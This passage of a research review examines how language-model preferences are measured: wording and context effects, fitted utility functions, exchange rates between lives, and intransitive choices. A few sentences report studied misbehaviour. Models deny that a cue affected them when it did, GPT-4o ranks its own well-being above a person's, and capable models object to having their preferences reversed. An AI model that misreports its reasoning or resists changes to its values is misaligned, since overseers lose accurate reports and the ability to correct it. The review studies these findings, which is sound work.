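| Rating with or without a written reason | 0.015–0.770 | 3 |

The effects in different rows were calculated with different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable. Thirteen of the 24 tests met the strict significance threshold, which is enough to refute the general assumption that preferences are stable, but many of the preferences did not detectably change.

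Khan and colleagues describe these changes as non-semantic, but some of them alter the question. Only the hiring manager's prompt includes the phrase "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could favour a letter with a long-term outlook, and role had its largest effect on the long-term orientation dimension. The instruction to give reasons is also ambiguous, because it puts them before the rating, while the answer template puts the rating first.

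To test extrapolability, they had the models answer a 24-question cultural survey as typical residents of 65 countries. An algorithm grouped the countries using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then again using every smaller combination of them. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension grouping little better than chance. With more dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groupings. Data from human respondents followed the same pattern, so this weakness is not specific to language models. Each model also impersonated a different set of countries, so differences between countries are mixed with differences between models.

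The steerability test compared models' impersonations with real answers from the 15 countries. When a model was simply told to answer as a person from a given country, the average distance between its answers and that country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt with worked examples, which a program had optimised on half of the questions, reduced the ratio to 1.94. On this measure, a country's opinions were still closer on average to another country's than to a model's imitation. Some of the gap may come from comparing a model's single choices with population averages, which tend to lie nearer the middle of a scale.

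A much-discussed study had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. In their final experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference", it chose that option every time.

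The two results are compatible, because someone who would call two candidates equal may still lean towards one when made to choose. The forced format measures that lean, but it can't show whether the lean would affect any decision in which the model could treat the two as equal. The "No preference" answer doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial either, because training may have taught it to give that answer to questions about the value of lives.

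In a small experiment with newer models, the question format changed the strength of preferences more than their direction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two tasks at a time from a set of twelve, first in free text and then in a structured format that forced a choice. The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry scores, with "do nothing" fixed at zero. Every task's score had the same sign in both formats, but some scores changed substantially. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, which left those scores poorly determined. A format that makes a model's choices more erratic can also shrink its scores without changing what it prefers.

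The same experiment made the options longer by offering two tasks in sequence. A sequence's score correlated imperfectly with the sum of the two tasks' scores. Haiku rated "do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of the same tasks. It may prefer shorter jobs. If so, the added length changed the options themselves as well as the wording of the question.

### What a sentence of context can do

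Real questions also come with context, such as a user's situation, an opinion or an earlier example. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added morally relevant details to 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' dilemmas. A detail might state the benefits of breaking a rule, describe a victim's suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with a family member. They kept the earlier method of averaging over three templates, two orders and ten repetitions, which should largely cancel out quirks of wording. Even so, nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were initially stricter shifted about as much as the others.

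In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models moral choices with added cues that most people would consider irrelevant. In one task, the model chose which of two groups to save, and a cue might be that the user would personally prefer to save one of them. Each cue had a counterpart that favoured the other group. They also adapted two existing question sets: BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday moral problems.

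| Task | Average shift from a cue | Average shift from rerunning the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Saving one of two groups | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

In an extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose one age group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence that said which group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

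The mirror images also revealed differences that neutral questions had hidden. In the first two tasks, about 40% of the conditions that looked balanced without a cue shifted more easily in one direction than the other. Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% in the first task and 10.5% on BBQ went against the cue. When Blandfort and colleagues asked about a sample of these cases afterwards, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them 78% of the time.

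In the group-saving task, letting models reason before answering cut the effect of emotional appeals, users' preferences and role-play by about 65%, but more than tripled the effect of three example choices. In their written reasoning, models often treated the examples as evidence about a hidden rule that they were supposed to follow, which may explain the increase.

Several studies report that irrelevant context also affects language models' answers to political questions. D'Avenia and Basile (2025) cite these studies as the motivation for their own tests in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*.

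### Which variation can be averaged out

Averaging is useful when the variation has nothing to do with the target. The six sources of variation in these studies differ in that respect:

| Source | How to isolate it | Can averaging remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Repeat the identical prompt | Yes |
| Option order | Swap the positions of the options | Yes, if every order appears equally often |
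| Labels | Swap "A" and "B" but leave the options in place | Yes, if each label appears equally often in each position |
| Paraphrase | Reword the question and change nothing else | Only for a chosen set of wordings |
| Answer format | Allow a tie, a rating or free text | No, because the possible answers differ |
| Surrounding context | Add or remove one piece of information | Only if the target is supposed to ignore it |

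The effects of option order and option labels are easy to confuse. When Khan and colleagues reversed their scale, "Very important" changed both its position and its number, so their experiment can't show which change mattered. With two options, a questioner can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations of order and label.

Putting each option first half the time solves the problem from the discussion of near-ties, in which a chatbot scored A 0.1 above B but gave whichever option came first a bonus of 0.5. It picks A 65% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The average is 52%, which correctly puts A ahead. But a strong order effect still distorts the size of a preference. If the gap is 1 and the bonus is 3, the chatbot picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when A comes second. The average is 55%, but without the bonus it would be 73%. Publishing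 only the average hides both the order effect and the strength of the preference.

Paraphrases are harder because nobody can list them all. Scherrer and colleagues weight their six forms equally, but acknowledge that the analyst has to choose the weights and that different weights can lead to different conclusions. If a model always says yes to four wordings and no to the other two, equal weights give a yes rate of 67%. But if three-quarters of real users ask in one of the last two ways, only 25% of users get a yes.

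Changing the format can change the question itself. Choosing between two cover letters is a different task from judging each on its merits, and a forced choice does not allow the answer "it depends". An average over formats would not describe the results in any one of them. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend *local* claims, limited to a particular setting, and tests that resemble the use that prompted the concern, such as having the model write essays if the concern is political bias in essays.

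When the context varies, the questioner has to decide which parts of it the target may depend on. A rule about smuggling medicine may reasonably distinguish a stranger from one's own child. Averaging over the two would erase part of the rule, so it is better to treat the relationship as another feature, like "user claims to be a clinician" in the ten-feature example. A user's stated preference should probably not affect whose life a model would save, but it should affect which restaurant the model recommends. Blandfort and colleagues leave open how to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence.

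### The comparison with human surveys

People's survey answers also depend on wording, so one could object that these studies hold language models to a standard that people would fail. Röttger and colleagues accept that people are sensitive to wording but maintain that models are far less stable. Their experiment did not test this comparison, because they did not put their ten wordings to human participants.

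Khan and colleagues compare the effects of format with the differences between countries, and show that changes in format can outweigh the cultural differences the questionnaire is supposed to detect. This is a serious problem for anyone measuring cultural values, even if people are just as sensitive to format. Whether they are remains open, because the comparison does not measure how much people react to a reversed scale.

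Moore and colleagues directly compared models with a total of 165 people and found the large models at least as consistent. Their measure may overstate the models' relative consistency, because it uses a model's probabilities but only a person's final answer. A model that drops from 60% yes to 40% yes gets an inconsistency score far below the maximum, while an equally torn person who changes their answer is counted as having reversed completely. But each participant in the paraphrase test saw every version of a question and could notice the repetition, which should have made people more consistent. The comparison covered only controversial American topics in English. It supports the reply for paraphrases and related questions, but it did not test people on open-ended answers or translations.

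Models' and people's answers can also vary by similar amounts but in different patterns. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of their dilemmas, and the added details moved people's answers by 8 to 12 points on average, well within the range for models. But people reacted most to family ties and least to spelled-out benefits, which had the largest effect on most models. Even for the best-matched model from each of six developers, the correlation between the model's shifts and people's across the dilemmas ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. A model whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people did when details were added.

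The reply does establish that sensitivity to wording does not prove a respondent lacks preferences. But a survey of people usually covers many respondents, whose individual quirks partly cancel. When a single model gives ten thousand answers, any quirk it has can recur in every one of them, like the persistent errors in the earlier theory that repetition could not correct. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such testing, accordingly warns that questionnaire results need not reflect stable moral beliefs.

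Survey researchers can keep the wording fixed and compare groups or years, assuming that the wording affects everyone similarly. That assumption is risky for models. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, Mistral's answers were further to the left when it was asked how it "perceives" the propositions than when it was asked for its "perspective". GPT-3.5's answers were closer to the centre when it was asked how it "perceives" them than when it was asked to "state" its opinion. The apparent political distance between two models can therefore depend on which wording the researcher chose.

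## Fitting a utility function to a model's choices, from 2025

Questionnaires score a model topic by topic, so they can't show whether its preferences are consistent across topics. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then tested how well a single set of utilities accounted for each model's choices. The fit was good for the more capable models, and the researchers concluded that such models have value systems.

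### The procedure

The outcomes are short sentences describing events of very different scales, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Mazeika and colleagues present two of them at a time as observations about the state of the world and ask which state the model would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". In the version of the study presented at the NeurIPS conference, they describe asking about each pair ten times in each order, with random sampling. If a model picks the kayak in 14 of the 20 replies, they record a 70% preference for it.

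They then fit a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome its own mean utility and variance. A program adjusts these 1,000 numbers until the choice probabilities they imply match the recorded percentages as closely as possible. The separate variances help keep erratic answers from being mistaken for low utility.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million replies per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead ask about 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes, which comes to 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total. They choose these pairs as follows:

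1. They draw 500 random pairs in which every outcome appears exactly twice, ask about them, and fit the utilities.
2. For every pair not yet used, they compute the gap between the two fitted means and count how many comparisons the two outcomes have had so far.
3. They keep the pairs that are both in the lowest 10% for the gap and in the lowest 20% for the count, and pick up to 500 of them at random. If too few pairs qualify, they relax both limits, and if necessary they fill the batch with random pairs.
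4. They ask about the new pairs, refit the utilities, and repeat, for 17 rounds in all.

Like Zhao and Jun's design, the rule favours near-ties, but it accounts for the uncertainty in each estimated gap only roughly, through how often the outcomes have appeared. Mazeika and colleagues report that it gives higher accuracy than random pairs for the same number of questions, but they don't say how much higher. A smaller list makes it feasible to ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) fitted the same kind of model to 144 scenarios and asked about all 10,296 pairs, ten times each. The 2N log₂ N formula would have limited this to about 2,065 pairs.

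### How well one scale fits

Mazeika and colleagues measured the fit on random pairs left out of the fitting. They counted a prediction as correct if the model more often picked the outcome with the higher fitted utility. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a program that answers "A" or "B" by flipping a coin. The last column of this table adds an imaginary model, explained below.

| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o | Imaginary five-tier model |
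|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of replies for the favoured option | 58.7% | 90.3% | 92% |
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% | 90% |
| Sampled triples that form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% | about 1% |

(Mazeika and colleagues give the cycle rates as logarithms, which convert to these percentages if they are to base 10, as on their chart. The coin flipper scores above 50% in the first row because twenty flips seldom split exactly ten–ten.)

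GPT-4o's answers are clearly far from random, but it is less certain how finely they distinguish between outcomes. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal tiers, from terrible to excellent, always prefers the higher tier, and answers at random within a tier. About four in five random pairs span two tiers. The fitted utilities would predict all of those correctly and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. So a model with only five grades of preference would score about as well as GPT-4o on all three measures. GPT-4o may well make finer distinctions, but these averages can't establish that it does.

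The accuracy of the fit rises with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The claim that coherence grows with capability is based on this correlation. However, the models also differ in size, age and training, and part of the trend may be due to weak models misunderstanding some of the outcomes.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, partly separated coherence from capability. They fitted utilities over 500 items and measured coherence as the average of |2P − 1| over the pairs, where P is the fitted chance of picking one item over the other. On a scale of 0 to 100, a model with no preferences scores 0. They then trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents describing a behavioural quirk. Averaged over four quirks, its coherence score fell from 65.3 to 33.4, while its average on capability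 tests fell only from 80.7 to 75.1. Among unmodified models, coherence did not consistently rise with size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 67.7, and the older Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 84.8.

### Lotteries, free answers and activations

Ranking outcomes doesn't show how far apart their utilities are, since utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 give the same order. Lotteries can test these distances. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving $100 has a utility of 1, an agent that maximises expected utility should give an even chance of either a utility of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to such lotteries and compared them with the expected utilities calculated from the outcomes. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller average errors, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was weaker, at −0.68, for lotteries where the model had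 to supply the probabilities itself. In one of these, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

They also tested whether models value some states as steps towards others, using 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and he ends up either promoted or burnt out. The utilities of the end states, combined with the probabilities of reaching them, predicted the utilities of the starting states more accurately in more capable models. When the researchers substituted implausible probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the prediction errors were much larger and no longer shrank as models became more capable.

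The researchers also tested the models without forced choices, using open-ended questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They then checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. Many of the earlier questionnaires did not show this much agreement between two formats. But both formats rely on verbal answers to hypothetical questions, and even the best models named a different option in up to 40% of cases.

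Finally, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. For the smallest model, the resulting utilities predicted choices barely better than chance, but accuracy rose with model size and approached that of utilities fitted directly to the answers. The larger models' activations therefore contain information about which outcomes the model will favour. To show that a model uses this information when it chooses, researchers would have to alter that information in the activations and see whether the choices change.

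### Exchange rates

The best-known results of the study concern how many units of one good a model would trade for another. The researchers elicit utilities for outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as different numbers of lives saved in a country, and fit a curve to each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single unit, and the slope a is how fast utility rises with quantity. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

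To find an exchange rate, set two curves equal and solve for one of the quantities. For American and Japanese lives,

a_A ln N_A + b_A = a_J ln N_J + b_J

If both curves have the same slope a, this simplifies to

N_A/N_J = e^((b_J − b_A)/a)

which doesn't depend on the quantity. Suppose that a = 0.5, b_A = 0 and b_J = 1.15. The rate is e^2.3, or about ten American lives for each Japanese life, however many lives are at stake.

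Now suppose that the Japanese curve has a slope of 0.4 and everything else stays the same. The equation becomes N_A = e^2.3 × N_J^0.8, and the rate changes with the quantity:

| Japanese lives | Equivalent American lives, equal slopes | Rate | Equivalent American lives, unequal slopes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 16,000 | 1.6 |
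| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 630,000 | 0.63 |

With unequal slopes, the imaginary model favours Japanese lives in small numbers and American lives in very large ones. The rate also depends on the direction of the calculation. It is 10 when starting from one Japanese life and about 18 when starting from one American life. Mazeika and colleagues combine the two directions into a single reciprocal rate, which is easy to chart but hides any dependence on quantity.

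They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. It also valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani lives. They note that GPT-4o may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

Rescaling all the utilities would change a and b by the same factor and leave these rates unchanged, so it doesn't matter that the noise sets the unit of utility. But small errors in utility change the rates by large factors. With a slope of 0.5, moving one curve up or down by 0.35 doubles or halves the rate. Mazeika and colleagues discard a good if its mean squared error exceeds 0.05, which still allows a typical error of 0.22 at individual points.

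A shallow slope makes this worse. If a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, its curves are nearly flat, and a slope of 0.05 turns a difference of only 0.115 between two countries into the same ten-to-one rate. The cut-off could easily miss this, because a nearly flat curve can fit its points well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicates the elicitation with 136 to 168 outcomes in each domain. As a partial safeguard, it checks whether saving more individuals receives a higher utility for each country, religion and animal species. This would detect a model whose choices didn't depend on the numbers at all, but a curve can rise steadily and still be too shallow to support a precise rate. The most direct check is to offer the model ten American lives against one Japanese life and see whether its answers split evenly.

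### The claim that value systems have emerged

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences *coherent* if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They cite how well a utility function fits models' choices as evidence that the models do more than repeat scattered biases from their training data, and they write that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

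Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models objected more to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, but were also more averse to gaining power by coercion. Larger models had similar utilities, which the researchers suspect comes from overlapping training data. They consider this compatible with their claim, because a utility function has far more structure than a list of separate biases and can guide decisions.

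They also caution that the results do not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values. In the February version, they conclude that the results suggest "genuine internal utilities". In the conference version, they drop the word "genuine" and add that utilities are awkward for representing moral prohibitions, so they can't be a complete account of value.

Utilities from different models are also less comparable because the prompt doesn't specify the current state of the world, so each model can assume its own. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might give "cancer has been cured" a low utility because the news changes nothing. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but report little distortion from it in practice.

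### Answers where there may be no preference

*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say that the alternatives were equal or that it depends, instead of forcing them to choose. Depending on the model, these neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses to questions about stated preferences. A utility function can represent "equal" as a tie, but it cannot represent "it depends", which some models chose most of the time.

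*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a much smaller effect in tests of social bias. Adding an option not to answer rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points, and when models did pick a side, they mostly picked the same one as before. The two results are compatible, because a model that declines a comparison when allowed to may still lean one way when forced to choose. But if a model regards two outcomes as equal and always breaks the tie the same way, its answers match those of a model with a strong preference, so the fitted utility gap between the outcomes will be large.

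Khan and colleagues aimed their "No preference" experiment at the GPT-4o exchange rates, and they treat its result as evidence against the "deeply ingrained biases" that Mazeika and colleagues describe. The result undermines the idea that GPT-4o openly ranks nationalities, but it is weaker evidence against the ten-to-one figure, because every question set one life against one life. A model that only broke ties in favour of Japan would choose the other option as soon as it saved more people, so its exchange rate would be close to one. With a true rate of ten, it would choose one Japanese life over, say, five American lives. Either GPT-4o makes such choices or the fitted curves are misleading, and adding a neutral option to one-against-one questions can't show which.

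### Position bias or indifference

The selection rule picks pairs that are nearly tied, where position bias matters most. Averaging over both orders stops the bias from reversing a preference, but if the AI always picks the first option, the average is a 50–50 split, which the Thurstonian model treats as a tie.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by picking the same letter whichever order the options come in. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They also show that, for many models, averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

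Either reading would explain the better predictions, since removing a position bias improves the fit whatever its cause. Suppose a model with almost no noise gives the first option a bonus of 0.5. It will pick whichever option comes first whenever the true gap is smaller than 0.5, so gaps of 0.1 and 0.4 both become ties. The car example fits this account equally well.

A further question could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose GPT-4o also answers "A" in both orders when the sum is $4,000, and reliably prefers $4,000 to $3,000. Then it can't be exactly indifferent between the car and each sum, because the car can't be worth both amounts. A wide band of apparent ties also makes exchange rates imprecise. The three published comparisons place the car's value between $1,000 and $10,000, a tenfold range that is as large as the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives.

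Failed answers can also create false ties. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unreadable reply in its replication as half a vote for each option, so a model that often refused to choose would look indifferent.

### Changing the wording and the task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors and odd capitalisation, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question after a long software-engineering task. The utilities from all these versions correlated highly, and utilities measured at different sampling temperatures had correlations above 0.99.

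That is much better than the questionnaires did under rewording. But the list runs from asteroid impacts to free kayaks, so a high correlation mainly shows that the broad order is stable. The software task also had nothing to do with the choices, whereas a model at work usually makes value-laden choices as part of the task.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task a model was doing when it chose between outcomes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model could reason briefly before it answered. Trhlik and colleagues then fitted Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes separately for each task.

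The broad order across categories held, but the order within categories changed substantially, as we would expect if only the coarse tiers are stable. The exchange rates, which drew attention to the method, are among its least stable results. They shifted by a median factor of 2.47, so a rate of ten under one task could easily be four or 25 under another.

In a second experiment, the same models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the order of the countries changed the choice in about a fifth of trials. Trhlik and colleagues excluded those trials, compared the rest across every pair of tasks, and found that the choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. More capable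 models may therefore be more consistent within one setting and less consistent between settings. Five models are too few to establish this, but the results complicate the claim that coherence simply rises with capability.

All five models ranked countries of the Global North higher when questioned without any task than they did on average across the five conditions. The no-task condition is therefore one more context, and its results do not represent an average of the others.

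### A consistent scale without a goal

Even a perfect fit would not show that a model pursues what it ranks highly. Suppose a researcher asks a capable model which of two cities has more people. Its answers will be transitive, a single scale will predict them, larger models will do better, and a probe may well be able to read the populations from the activations. None of this means that the model would try to make cities grow. Most of the evidence in *Utility Engineering* likewise shows that a model applies a consistent scale when asked which state of the world it prefers, but that scale could equally be the model's estimate of what a helpful assistant, or a typical writer, would say.

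Mazeika and colleagues' own experiments illustrate the problem. To compare models with politicians, they told Llama 3.3 70B that it was Joe Biden, Donald Trump or one of about 30 other political figures or party averages, and fitted utilities to its answers in each role. The results were sensible, with a correlation of 0.98 between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between those for Sanders and Trump. One network can therefore produce many utility functions, depending on a sentence in the prompt. The one it produces without such a sentence may still be special, because it belongs to the character that users normally meet. To find out whether that character acts on its utilities, researchers have to observe what the model does when a choice has consequences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between a model's utilities and its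 behavior.

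## Whether intransitive choices come from noise or from several orderings

A single utility function never fits a model's choices perfectly, and the fitting procedure treats the mismatches as noise. In 2026 several research groups questioned this. A model that contradicts itself may have one ranking that it applies unreliably, switch between several rankings that are each consistent, or have no ranking at all.

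### How consistent rankings produce inconsistent choices

Suppose a chatbot draws one of two rankings at random each time it answers. It ranks A first, then B, then C in 60% of its replies, and C first, then A, then B in the other 40%. Both rankings put A above B, so it always picks A over B. Only the first puts A and B above C, so it picks each of them over C 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates, which is 100%. The chatbot violates this condition even though each of its rankings is consistent.

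The majority choices in this example still form a ranking, with A above B and B above C. With three rankings, they can form a cycle instead, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for voters in the eighteenth century. Suppose the chatbot uses the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B a third of the time each. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the chatbot makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time.

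### Seven models and four tasks

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that language models behave like Condorcet's voters. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four domains. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which US city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in a domain in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

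The researchers first tested whether a single utility could explain the answers:

1. For each item, they computed the average rate at which the model picked it over the other 49, and sorted the items by that average.
2. For every three items in that order, they checked whether the model picked the first over the third at least as often as strong stochastic transitivity requires. If it picked the first over the second 80% of the time, the second over the third 70% and the first over the third 65%, the shortfall was 15 points. They averaged the shortfalls over all triples.
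3. They fitted a curve in which the choice rate depends only on the gap between two items' averages and never falls as the gap grows. This curve stands in for a single utility with the same noise on every item.
4. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve to see how often chance alone would produce so large a shortfall.

Nearly every combination of model and task failed the test. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each wording and option order to rule out effects of either, and all 28 combinations failed. But the size of the violations varied greatly, with a typical excess over the simulations of 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities.

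They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the mixture first draws one of up to five sets of scores. With probability α it then ignores the scores and flips a coin, because models sometimes say that they are choosing at random. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If the scores it has drawn for A and B are a and b,

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α)/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

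The table shows the effective number of rankings in each fit. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, and 1.96 for the 60–40 mixture above. An asterisk marks a fit where the estimation did not converge properly.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
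| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The largest numbers are the least certain because they are close to the maximum of five. In tests on artificial data generated from known rankings, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

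Adding rankings always makes the data easier to fit, so Chawla and colleagues also hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on them. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. OLMo appears to have almost five rankings of cities in the table, but a high count is weak evidence for several rankings if they don't improve predictions.

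### Rankings of facts

Cities have only one true order by population, so at most one of a model's several rankings can be correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver 41st in its main ranking and third in two others, which together account for 41% of the weight. Denver is actually 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral task. But the same statistical method finds both, and its output doesn't show whether a model's multiple rankings reflect confusion or plural values.

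The human answers to the car dilemmas are easier to interpret. About 59% of the weight goes to a ranking that spares children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that spares doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. These answers came from many people, who may well disagree about whom to save. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the first human ranking, but Gemma 3 12B's rankings fit neither. The researchers acknowledge having no independent evidence for the rankings they infer, and suggest looking for it in models' written reasoning or activations.

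### One utility with uneven noise

The test by Chawla and colleagues is evidence against a single utility with the same kind of noise on every item. Their claim that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the violations is broader than this. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model that allows the noise to differ between items. Unequal noise can violate strong stochastic transitivity even with a single ordering, and can even produce choices that look like a mixture of rankings.

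Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with noise that has standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The model practically always picks A over B. It picks B over C with probability Φ(1/√(0.1² + 10²)) = Φ(0.1), or 54%, and A over C with probability Φ(0.2), or 58%. These rates are close to those of the chatbot with two rankings because the noise on C usually puts it either above both A and B or below both. The utilities come out in the order A–B–C 54% of the time and C–A–B 42% of the time, and C lands between A and B in the remaining 4%. A single utility with one very noisy option is therefore nearly equivalent to a mixture of two rankings. DeepSeek's Denver looks like such an option. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture with single Bradley–Terry rankings, but a single Thurstonian utility with unequal variances would have been a stronger baseline.

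Majority cycles are better evidence against a single utility, because no Thurstonian model can produce one, however uneven its noise. GPT-OSS 20B produced one on the car dilemmas. It preferred hitting a male athlete to hitting a male executive, the executive to an old woman, and the old woman to the athlete. The average shortfall combines such cycles with milder violations, so it doesn't show how common the cycles are.

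Even a majority cycle can come from a single rule rather than several rankings. A buyer might choose the cheaper of two laptops unless the prices differ by less than $100, and then choose the faster one. Suppose laptop A costs $1,160, B costs $1,080 and C costs $1,000, and the more expensive ones are faster. The buyer always picks A over B and B over C for speed, but C over A for price. No mixture of rankings can reproduce this, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices, so in a mixture their rates can add up to at most 200%. The rates add up to exactly 200% in Condorcet's example and to 300% for the laptop buyer.

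| How the choices arise | A over B | B over C | C over A | Majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rankings, 60–40 | 100% | 60% | 40% | no |
| One utility, erratic C | 100% | 54% | 42% | no |
| Condorcet's three rankings | 67% | 67% | 67% | yes |
| Laptop rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |

The study's own results suggest that several rankings are at most part of the explanation. In nine of the 28 combinations, the mixture model settled on roughly one ranking although the choices had failed the transitivity test. Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas is one of them. Something else must have caused those failures, such as uneven noise, a rule that compares different attributes for different pairs, or a poor fit of the curve used in the test. (The derivation of that curve works best when the items' scores lie close together.)

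People make intransitive choices too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which finds that these choices cluster among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations of transitivity are rare once researchers account for noise in the answers.

### Improving one option in steps

Another way to look for cycles is to make one option gradually better and compare each version with a fixed alternative. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar did this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), using 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, and kept only the "ladders" that GPT-5.5 put in the intended order. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before, with "A human is happy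 for ten minutes" in the middle.

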